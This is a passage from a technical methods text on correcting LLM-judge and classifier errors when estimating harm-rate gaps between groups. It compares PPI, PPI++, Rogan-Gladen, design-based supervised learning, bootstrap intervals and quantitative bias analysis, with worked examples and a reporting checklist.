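### How much weight to give the classifier

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight, λ:

$$\hat{p}_{\lambda} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m - \bar{w}).$$

A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, because the classifier's expected flag rate is the same in a random sample as in all the texts. With $n$ labelled texts and $N$ others, the weight with the smallest variance is

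$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, w)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(w)}.$$

Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels and unlimited texts, λ is the share of flagged texts that are harmful minus the share of unflagged texts that are harmful. For group A, those shares are 47.1% and 2.4%, so λ is about 0.45.

In the sample above, the classifier flagged 18.0% of the labelled texts but only 17.0% of all texts, so the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful texts. On average, each extra flag corresponds to 0.45 extra harmful texts. PPI++ therefore lowers the human estimate by 0.45 points, from 11.2% to about 10.8%. Plain PPI lowers it by 1 point, which overcorrects.

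With unlimited texts and the best λ, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) - \lambda^2 m(1-m)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0900 - 0.0281}{500}} = 1.11 \text{ points}.$$

Reaching the same precision without the classifier would take about 730 human-labelled texts. The classifier therefore saves about 230 human labels, and scoring more texts with it won't increase that saving.

Plain PPI is more precise than the human labels alone only when the best λ is above one half, which is unlikely when harm is rare. Suppose 0.5% of a group's texts are harmful and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5%. The best λ is then 0.07, and plain PPI has about three times the standard error of the human labels alone. PPI++ is slightly more precise than the human labels alone, and the improvement is equivalent to adding about 29 labels to 500.

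A nearly useless classifier does little damage under PPI++ because its λ is close to zero, whereas it makes the Rogan-Gladen correction very imprecise.

Researchers estimate λ from the labelled sample, and PPI++ is guaranteed to be no worse than human labels alone only when that sample is large. At a true rate of 0.5%, about 8% of random samples of 500 texts contain no harmful text at all. The formula then gives zero for λ, the rate and the standard error, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

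### The gap as a difference of two estimates

To correct the gap, a researcher computes the estimate for each group from that group's own labelled texts, with its own λ, and subtracts. If the samples are independent, the variances add up. With 500 labelled texts per group and unlimited scored texts, the running example gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
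|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.34 | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| Plain PPI | 1.45 | 1.04 | 1.79 |
| PPI++ | 1.11 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.99 | 1.36 | 2.41 |

All four methods estimate the true gap of 6 points. Matching PPI++ would take about 720 texts per group with human labels alone and about 1,630 with Rogan-Gladen.

Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds in general for yes-or-no labels and large random samples. Plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the classifier is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach without further assumptions. Estimating the true rate and both error rates jointly by maximum likelihood gives the same variance as PPI++ with the best λ.

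When a judge gives ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, a single λ is no longer always the best choice. In a simulation with three possible ratings, Chen and colleagues got the narrowest intervals by estimating the average true value separately for each rating. The PPI and PPI++ intervals still had correct coverage, so the choice of method affected only the width of the intervals.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, in three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model. Each match-up had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods could use a tenth of them as human labels. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and match-up, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

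The test is good evidence against using Rogan-Gladen with weak judges, but poor evidence that the judges were useful, because it doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 votes give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, which is narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so they could add little information to the human labels.

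### When the labelled texts come from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues object that PPI becomes biased when the true rate of harmful texts differs between the labelled and the scored texts. PPI assumes that the average difference between the classifier's label and the hand label is the same in both sets. That average changes with the true rate, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Rogan-Gladen relies only on the error rates staying the same.

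The table below adds PPI and PPI++ to the two earlier examples of a retrained language model. In both examples, a researcher uses the old labelled texts to correct group A's new measured rate.

| What changed | True rate | Measured rate | Plain PPI | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate fell from 10% to 4% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| False positive rate fell from 10% to 7% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

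The first row is Lee and colleagues' case, and Rogan-Gladen is the only method that gives the correct answer. In the second row, its assumption fails and it does worst. PPI++ comes closest, mainly because it stays near the old human labels, which happen to still be correct.

The two papers don't really contradict each other. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled texts are a random sample of the scored ones and leave other cases to future work. If the labels come from a fresh random sample of those texts, Lee and colleagues' objection doesn't apply and PPI++ is the better choice. If the labels are old, Rogan-Gladen is better as long as the researcher has good reason to think that the error rates still apply to the scored texts.

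The objection clearly applies to using one group's labels for another, because the study is trying to find out whether the groups' true rates differ. The following gaps result from using group B's labelled texts to correct both groups, when the true gap is 6 points.

| Classifier's specificity, A / B | Measured gap | Plain PPI | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
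| 0.95 / 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

PPI and PPI++ need labels from each group. With labels from only one group, plain PPI subtracts the same 4 points from both groups' rates, so the gap doesn't change. PPI++ multiplies the measured gap by λ, here 0.39, which shrinks it whether it was too large or too small. Pooling both groups' labelled texts causes the same problems. Rogan-Gladen can use one group's labels to correct the other, but only when the classifier's error rates are equal in both groups.

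### Samples with extra flagged texts

Plain PPI needs weights if people have labelled extra flagged texts. Suppose the classifier flags 1,700 of 10,000 texts about group A, and people label 250 flagged and 250 unflagged texts. They find that about 118 of the flagged texts and 6 of the unflagged ones are harmful. The classifier therefore flags about 126 more texts in this sample than are harmful, which overstates the rate by about 25 percentage points. Unweighted PPI subtracts those 25 points from the 17% flag rate for all 10,000 texts, giving a rate of about −8%.

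*Design-based supervised learning* solves this by using the chance that each text had of being in the sample. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each text's label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{y}_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - f_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted label, $y_i$ is the reference label, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of being selected for labelling. The prediction can be the classifier's own label or the output of a second model that predicts the human label from the classifier's label and other features.

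In the example, the chance of selection is 250/1,700 for a flagged text and 250/8,300 for an unflagged one. Texts that nobody labelled keep the classifier's label, as do texts on which the two labels agree. A flagged text that the raters call harmless gets a value of 1 − 6.8 = −5.8, and an unflagged text that they call harmful gets 33.2. These values make no sense for single texts, but their average is the correct 10%:

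$$\frac{1{,}700 - 132 \times 6.8 + 6 \times 33.2}{10{,}000} \approx 0.10.$$

The standard error is about 1.0 points, compared with 1.1 for PPI++ and a random 500, so the extra flagged texts make the rate slightly more precise. All the information about missed harm here comes from six texts, and one more or one fewer would move the rate by a third of a point.

The average is unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as the researcher knows each text's probability of selection and none is zero. A sample that leaves out texts with very low scores fails this condition. Egami and colleagues tested the method with LLM labels on 18 social-science tasks. They found little bias, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

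The method also assumes that all the texts are available from the start and that the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the labels contain errors.

### Regression with a misclassified outcome

Researchers often use a regression to estimate the gap while accounting for other differences between the texts, such as prompt topic or length. They can use the corrected values from design-based supervised learning as the outcome in that regression. TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead model the classifier's errors, with a method they call maximum likelihood adjustment.

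It fits two models together. The main model gives the probability that a text is harmful, based on the group and the other variables, $x$. The error model gives the probability that the classifier produces its label $w$, based on the true label $y$ and on $x$. For a labelled text, the likelihood is

$$P(y \mid x)\,P(w \mid y, x).$$

For a text without a human label, the true label could be 0 or 1, so the method adds up both possibilities:

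$$\sum_{y=0}^{1} P(y \mid x)\,P(w \mid y, x).$$

If group is the only variable and each group has its own error rates, this is the joint likelihood that Chen and colleagues found to be as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with two predictors, 1,000 to 10,000 texts and 100 to 400 human labels. The classifier was right about 72% of the time. In one simulation its errors were unrelated to the predictors, and in the other they had a 0.1 correlation with one predictor. Using the classifier's labels without correction gave biased results in both simulations, and the bias was large in the second.

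Their adjustment was the only correction whose estimates approached the true values in both simulations. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing human labels several times and pools the results, stayed biased even with more labels. A method based on published error rates was nearly right only when errors were unrelated to the predictors. Using the human labels alone also gave unbiased estimates. When errors were related to the predictors, only in large datasets was the adjustment much more precise than the human labels alone. The adjustment's 95% intervals were inaccurate when there were few human labels.

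The adjustment depends on a correct error model, which in a bias study has to allow error rates to differ by group. If the model assumes the same error rates for both groups, the true gap has to equal the measured gap divided by J. With unlimited scored texts, the adjustment could then never produce a gap below 9 points in the running example, regardless of the human labels.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend a statistical test of whether the classifier's errors depend on the other variables. Failing to detect a difference between groups isn't enough reason to leave the group out of the error model. They also suggest reporting the uncorrected result, since it is often a lower bound on the effect. It may not be a lower bound when the errors depend on the group.

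### Averaging calibrated probabilities

Some classifiers return a probability of harm, and a researcher might estimate each group's rate of harmful texts by averaging these probabilities. The estimates can be wrong for every group even if the classifier is perfectly *calibrated* on all texts together, meaning that about 30% of the texts it scores at 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other score.

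Suppose the running example has equally many texts about both groups. Across both groups, 44.8% of flagged texts and 1.6% of unflagged texts are harmful. If a researcher gives every text the corresponding probability as its score, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But they average 8.9% for group A and 5.1% for group B, so the gap is 3.9 points instead of 6. Every flagged text gets the same score, although 47.1% of flagged texts about group A are harmful, compared with 40.0% of those about group B.

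The average probability $f$ gives group $g$'s true rate exactly when the differences between labels and probabilities average to zero within the group:

$$E[\,y - f \mid g\,] = 0.$$

Calibration at every score within the group is sufficient but not necessary, because scores that are too high for some of the group's texts can offset scores that are too low for others.

*Multicalibration* aims for calibration within many groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to LLM judges that choose the better of two replies. The method, CallM, adjusts the judge's stated confidence using human preferences and a numerical representation of the two replies. The groups depend on which reply came first, which was longer, and whether the judge's own model family had written either one.

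Across five benchmarks, CallM reduced the judge's worst calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The paper reports no strong evidence of remaining error in 12 of 14 tests, but this standard is very lenient because only a p-value below 0.00001 counted as strong evidence.

CallM doesn't require group labels, because it can find errors through patterns in the texts. But the paper proves that a judge can be calibrated on everything the method detects and still be wrong for a particular group. Adding group membership to the input removes this problem in theory, and reduced the remaining errors on every benchmark. Researchers who study bias know which group each prompt names, so they have no reason to leave this information out.

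None of the groups were demographic. The method also needs many labels. Without group information, the remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest benchmark, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. In a study with a few hundred labels per group, the adjusted probabilities may therefore be wrong for some groups.

A fresh labelled sample can both check and correct the classifier's probabilities. The average difference between the human labels and the probabilities in that sample is the bracketed term in the PPI formula, with probabilities in place of yes-or-no flags. PPI++ can therefore use the probabilities directly, and better calibration makes its estimate more precise.

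### How often label errors change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM labels lead to a wrong conclusion about two groups of texts. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including hate speech detection, and tested 2,361 differences between pairs of groups. Some pairs differed in a keyword and others in recorded information, such as the author's gender.

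GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed another 4%. Averaging the risk of a false difference with the risk of a missed or reversed one gives 31%. For the smallest models, this average was about 50%, barely better than the 53% for random labels.

Part of this comes from how the researchers define a wrong conclusion. They treat the significance test on the human labels as the truth, so a difference with p = 0.06 counts as no difference. For such borderline cases, false positives approached 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold, even though the researchers had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier.

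The models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee correct comparisons. In one task, a configuration with an F1 score of 0.93 got half of the comparisons wrong.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the comparisons without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. PPI limits the effect of this choice because, with random labelled samples, every classifier leads to an estimate of the same true gap, and the choice of classifier mainly affects the precision.

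Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones, without correction, left a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no LLM labels lowered it to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts where the LLM seems likely to be wrong and weights them accordingly, lowered it to the intended 5%. But these two corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best overall results, with a combined risk of about 20%.

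This does not contradict the result that PPI++ is never worse than human labels alone, because that result is for large samples and the best λ. Most of the datasets were also small. The largest had about 10,000 texts, and people could have labelled up to 70% of a dataset, which leaves few unlabelled texts for the classifier to score. In the running example, PPI++ achieves half of the possible reduction in variance when the classifier scores only 500 texts besides the 500 labelled ones. Researchers studying bias can generate as many texts as they like, so they should come closer to the full benefit.

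Baumann and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected mixture when missing a real difference would be worse than finding a false one. This is bad advice for a gap between demographic groups. With 100 labels per group, PPI++ would detect the 6-point gap in the running example about 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the human labels alone. The uncorrected labels would show a significant gap almost every time, but they would also show one almost every time if both groups had a true rate of 4% and the sensitivity and specificities stayed the same.

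## Putting an interval on the gap, with labels and without

A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved an estimate, but it covers only the kinds of chance included in its calculation. The usual interval around a measured gap treats every text as an independent draw and every classifier label as correct, so it can be very narrow and still exclude the true gap.

### Two intervals for the same gap

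In the running example, the true rates are 10% for group A and 4% for group B, and the classifier measures 17.0% and 8.0%. With 10,000 texts per group, the usual interval for the gap is 9.0 ± 0.9 points, which excludes the true gap of 6. If people label 500 of each group's texts, PPI++ gives about 6.0 ± 2.6 points. The second interval is nearly three times as wide, but intervals calculated this way include the true gap in about 95% of samples.

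Generating more texts makes the usual interval less likely to include the true gap, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. It would include the true gap about 70% of the time with 500 texts per group, 17% with 2,000 and almost never with 10,000. The PPI++ interval barely changes with more texts, since about 98% of its variance comes from the labelled samples. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reporting that share, which shows readers whether more texts or more labels would narrow the interval.

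### What the usual interval covers

| Source of uncertainty | Included in the usual interval? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts the model happened to write | Yes | More texts |
| Which prompts the researcher chose | No | More prompts |
| Which texts people labelled | No | More labels |
| Variation between runs of an LLM judge | Yes, if the judge labels each text once | Averaging several runs per text |
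| Choice of judge and instructions | No | Correction with reference labels, or several judges |
| Disputed reference labels | No | More raters, a clearer definition |

The choice of prompts can affect the interval's width more than the number of texts does. Suppose each group's 10,000 texts come from 200 prompts, with 50 texts per prompt, and the labels of two texts from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. If the two groups have unrelated prompts, the uncorrected interval is ± 2.2 points instead of ± 0.9. Generating more texts from the same prompts could not narrow it below ± 2.0 points.

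Intervals based only on repeated runs are narrower still. Messing (2026) re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The test's published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Once Messing included variation between tasks and between the software setups that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

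If a judge labels each text several times, the researcher should average each text's labels before calculating the interval. Fiedler did this with Mistral Large's five verdicts per question, because counting each verdict as a separate question would have given the judge too much weight in PPI++.

Messing also measured how much the score depends on the choice of judge. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, while variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. In a test on Chatbot Arena, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the target only 78% of the time when computed from 2,000 comparisons. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and instructions contained it at least 95% of the time.

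The target in that test was the average over three judges and five versions of the instructions, not the human votes. Averaging over judges therefore makes a score depend less on any one judge, but it can't remove a mistake they all make. The 43.8% also applies to a single score, and much of that variation would cancel in a gap. If a second judge's false positive rate is 3 points higher for both groups in the running example, both measured rates rise by almost 3 points, but the gap changes by only 0.2 points. A researcher should therefore calculate the gap separately with each judge and compare the results.

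### A bootstrap over prompts

A bootstrap simulates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data. The steps below apply it to a gap between two groups that share the same prompts.

1. Draw as many prompts as the study used, with replacement. Take all the texts from each drawn prompt, for both groups, and count them twice if the prompt comes up twice.
2. If the labelled texts are part of the scored ones, let their reference labels come along with the prompts. If they are a separate sample, resample that sample separately, again by whole prompts.
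3. Recalculate everything that the correction uses, including the error rates or λ, and correct each group's rate.
4. Subtract one corrected rate from the other, leaving any negative rates as they are.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Resampling whole prompts keeps similar texts together and preserves the pairing between groups. A prompt that elicits harmful text about both groups raises both rates, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference. Crayton used this kind of bootstrap to compare follow-up prompts, resampling questions rather than cases because the 300 matched cases contained only 112 different questions.

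Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when there are few prompts, and Arawjo advises against them for samples below 100. In one of his tests, which compared eight prompts on 20 items, the standard bootstrap interval contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and a version meant to be more accurate contained it only 82% of the time. For small paired samples with yes-or-no labels, he recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adjusts the counts first. Sheng and colleagues used ten sentence openings, which are too few to infer much about other openings with any method, so an interval for such a study should be presented as covering only the openings it used.

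Even a corrected interval sometimes misses the true gap. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but PPI++ with the larger labelled sample gave an interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points. The randomly chosen third of the questions that supplied the labels may have been unusual. That is a likelier cause than the judge's poor quality, which Fiedler blames, because PPI++ stays essentially unbiased even with a poor judge. The interval also missed with a second judge, but that adds little evidence because both runs used the same split of the questions.

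### The bootstrap in a study of AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combines a clustered bootstrap with the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, and the researchers estimated its error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs.

Pairs from the same paper aren't independent, so each of 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers with replacement and pooled their pairs. Each round then drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, based on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs being labeled correctly, and applied the correction.

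GPT-5.4 labeled 6.0% of the 19,901 pairs from two different human reviewers as similar. The usual interval would be 5.7% to 6.3%. The corrected rate is 3.4%, with an interval from 0.0% to 7.7%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate, which by itself adds about 4 points in each direction.

The interval should probably be wider, because the 164 labelled pairs come from only 32 papers and the bootstrap draws the error rates as if the pairs were independent. The researchers also built the labelled set from criticisms that scientists had singled out as unique and from pairs they had matched by hand. If those pairs were easier to judge than a random sample, the estimated error rates are too low, and resampling the same pairs can't reveal that.

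For pairs of one human and one AI reviewer, the corrected rate is 5.1% (0.3% to 9.0%). This interval overlaps substantially with the one for two humans, but overlap is a poor test of the difference because both corrections use the same uncertain error rates. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the false positive rate and leaves the measured difference of 1.5 points divided by J, or about 1.8 points. Subtracting the rates within each bootstrap round would therefore give a narrower interval for the difference than combining the two separate intervals would.

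That precision depends on the judge having the same error rates for both kinds of pair. The researchers call this plausible but untested, since the labelled set contains no pairs from two humans. A false positive rate only about 1.6 points higher for the human–AI pairs would explain the whole difference. Unequal error rates are unlikely to explain why the rate for two different AI reviewers, 20.9%, is so much higher than the rate for human pairs. The false positive rate would have to be about 15 points higher for the AI pairs, and the judge wrongly labelled only three of 94 dissimilar pairs.

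### When the labelled sample contains no errors

A bootstrap can't produce an error that is absent from the labelled sample. In Crayton's balanced sample, the classifier missed none of the 23 positive responses under the Neutral prompt and none of the 20 under the Confidence prompt. Every bootstrap round would therefore use a sensitivity of exactly 1 for both prompts.

A Bayesian calculation avoids this by drawing each rate from a distribution of plausible values. If an error occurred $x$ times in $n$ cases, a common choice, known as the Jeffreys prior, gives

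$$\text{error rate} \sim \text{Beta}\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2},\; n - x + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Finding no misses in 23 cases still allows a false negative rate of up to about 10%. The program draws a measured rate, a sensitivity and a false positive rate for each group, corrects each group's measured rate, and subtracts one corrected rate from the other. Crayton's very wide interval for the corrected difference between the two prompts came from 200,000 such draws, which also gave a 68.5% probability that the difference was above zero.

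Arawjo suggests a simpler safeguard for when the judge and the raters agree on every label in the sample. Researchers add two invented texts to each group, one false positive and one false negative, and disclose that they did so. The estimated signed error is still zero, but its estimated uncertainty is now above zero.

### When people dispute the reference labels

All these intervals treat the reference labels as correct. To allow for labeling mistakes, a researcher can assume a limit on how far those mistakes might move each group's rate. Crayton allowed 5 points in either direction for each prompt, so a difference between two prompts could move by up to 10 points. Of the three differences measured with the main rater's labels, only the largest kept its sign, with bounds of −26.7 to −6.7 points. The 5-point limit is illustrative, but it is close to the share of responses on which the two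 LLM raters disagreed.

In the running example, allowing one point per group widens the PPI++ interval from 3.4–8.6 points to 1.4–10.6. The gap would still be above zero, but its size would be much less certain.

Medical researchers do similar calculations when they doubt their reference diagnosis. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tests a program that looks for strokes on head scans. The dataset recorded only the radiologists' final consensus, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the radiologists disagreed. They recalculated the program's accuracy for a grid of assumed error rates in the consensus, then for 50,000 random draws of those rates. They discarded draws that implied negative numbers of patients and reported the share that remained. A bias study that keeps each rater's labels can base its assumed error rates on how often the raters disagreed.

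### Bounds for a published gap without labels

Many published bias scores come without labelled texts. Epidemiologists handle similar cases with quantitative bias analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions about the errors. As *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains, the observed data can't supply the error rates, so researchers have to choose values or ranges, usually from validation studies.

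Suppose a paper reports rates of 12.5% for group A and 8.0% for group B, as in the equal-error example. A reader who knows similar classifiers might assume a sensitivity between 70% and 90% and a false positive rate between 3% and 7%. A group's corrected rate is highest when both are at their lowest, and lowest when both are at their highest. The smallest possible gap is therefore A's lowest corrected rate minus B's highest, and the largest is A's highest minus B's lowest.

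| Assumption about the two groups' error rates | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivities within 10 points of each other, false positive rates within 2 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Anywhere in the assumed ranges | −0.8 | 13.0 |

All three rows use the same ranges for the error rates. The bounds vary so much because the limit on how far those rates may differ between groups changes from row to row, and that limit is also the hardest assumption to support without labels.

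*Vitamin D and Calcium Supplement Use and High-Risk Breast Cancer* shows the same contrast between equal and unequal error rates. It found a lower risk of breast cancer among carriers of BRCA gene mutations who took vitamin D. The researchers then tested whether mistaken reports of supplement use could have reversed the direction of that association. When people with and without cancer had equal error rates, a reversal required a sensitivity below 0.6 and a specificity below 0.3, which makes J negative and the reports worse than random guesses. When the error rates differed, a reversal was possible even with both values above 0.6, if people without cancer reported more accurately. The researchers considered this unlikely because they expected people with cancer to report more accurately. A bias study would need a comparable reason to believe that the classifier's errors don't favour one group.

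A reader can also draw the error rates at random and report the middle 95% of the corrected gaps instead of the extremes. If each group's error rates are drawn separately and uniformly from the ranges above, the interval is about 2 to 10 points. If both groups get the same rates in each draw, the interval can't extend beyond 5.2 to 7.1 points. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports both kinds of scenario side by side, which is a good practice for bias scores too.

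These calculations should also include ordinary sampling error, as *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* does for diagnoses recorded with mistakes. This means drawing the measured rates at random as well. With 10,000 independent texts per group, including sampling error would barely widen the range of 2 to 10 points.

Some assumed error rates are impossible given the measured rate. If harmful texts are more likely to be flagged than harmless ones, a group with a measured rate of 8.0% can't have a false positive rate above 8.0%. A reader who draws false positive rates from a range that extends to 10% should discard the impossible draws and report how many there were, as BrainScan did.

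### The difference in errors that would explain the gap

The calculation can also start from an assumed true gap and find the errors that would produce the published one. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* does this for patients whose stress never entered their medical records, calculating how common they would have to be in the comparison group for the result to fit true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5.

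For a bias score, the most useful starting point is a true gap of zero. If both groups have the same true rate $p$ and the classifier has the same sensitivity for both, the measured gap comes entirely from false positives, and

$$\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B = \frac{m_A - m_B}{1-p}.$$

In the equal-error example, the measured gap is 4.5 points. If both true rates were 4%, a difference of 4.7 points (4.5 / 0.96) in the false positive rates would explain all of it. With a sensitivity of 80%, those false positive rates would be 9.7% for group A and 5.0% for group B. Smaller differences would explain part of the gap. If B's true rate and error rates stay the same, a false positive rate 3.2 points higher for A would fit a true gap of 2 points, and one 1.6 points higher would fit a true gap of 4 points.

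A difference in sensitivity alone couldn't explain this gap. It would have to be 4.5 / 0.04, or more than 100 points.

Whether 4.7 points is plausible depends on the classifier and the texts. In Wang and Song's test, GLM's false positive rate was at least 6.8 points higher for Black people than for any other group, which is a reason for caution. Smaller differences in error rates can produce smaller gaps. Dhamala and colleagues found a 2.2-point gap in negative sentiment between male and female prompts. If 5% of the texts in both groups were really negative, a false positive rate 2.3 points higher for the male prompts would produce that gap.

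The required difference also determines how many texts must be labelled to check whether the false positive rates differ by that much. If the classifier's false positive rate is 5% for both groups, labelling about 340 harmless texts per group gives an 80% chance of ruling out a 4.7-point difference. Anyone could run this check on a published score if the researchers released the texts with the classifier's labels.

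### What to report

Arawjo, Fiedler and Crayton each give a checklist for studies that use automatic judges. Adapted to a gap between groups, a report should state:

- the definition of the property, and the classifier's exact version, instructions, cut-off and number of runs per text
- how the researcher chose the prompts, how many prompts and texts each group has, and whether the groups share prompts
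- how the researcher drew the labelled texts, with any selection probabilities, and whether anyone used them to tune the classifier
- who the raters were, what they could see, how often they agreed and how the researcher settled disagreements
- each group's true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, with intervals for sensitivity, for the false positive rate and for the differences between groups
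- the measured gap and the corrected gap, with the correction method and whether each group had its own labels
- which sources of uncertainty the interval includes, what the bootstrap resampled, and how much of the variance comes from the labelled sample
- how the gap changes with another judge, another cut-off or each rater's own labels
- without labelled texts, the assumed ranges of error rates, the resulting bounds, and the difference in false positive rates that would explain the whole gap
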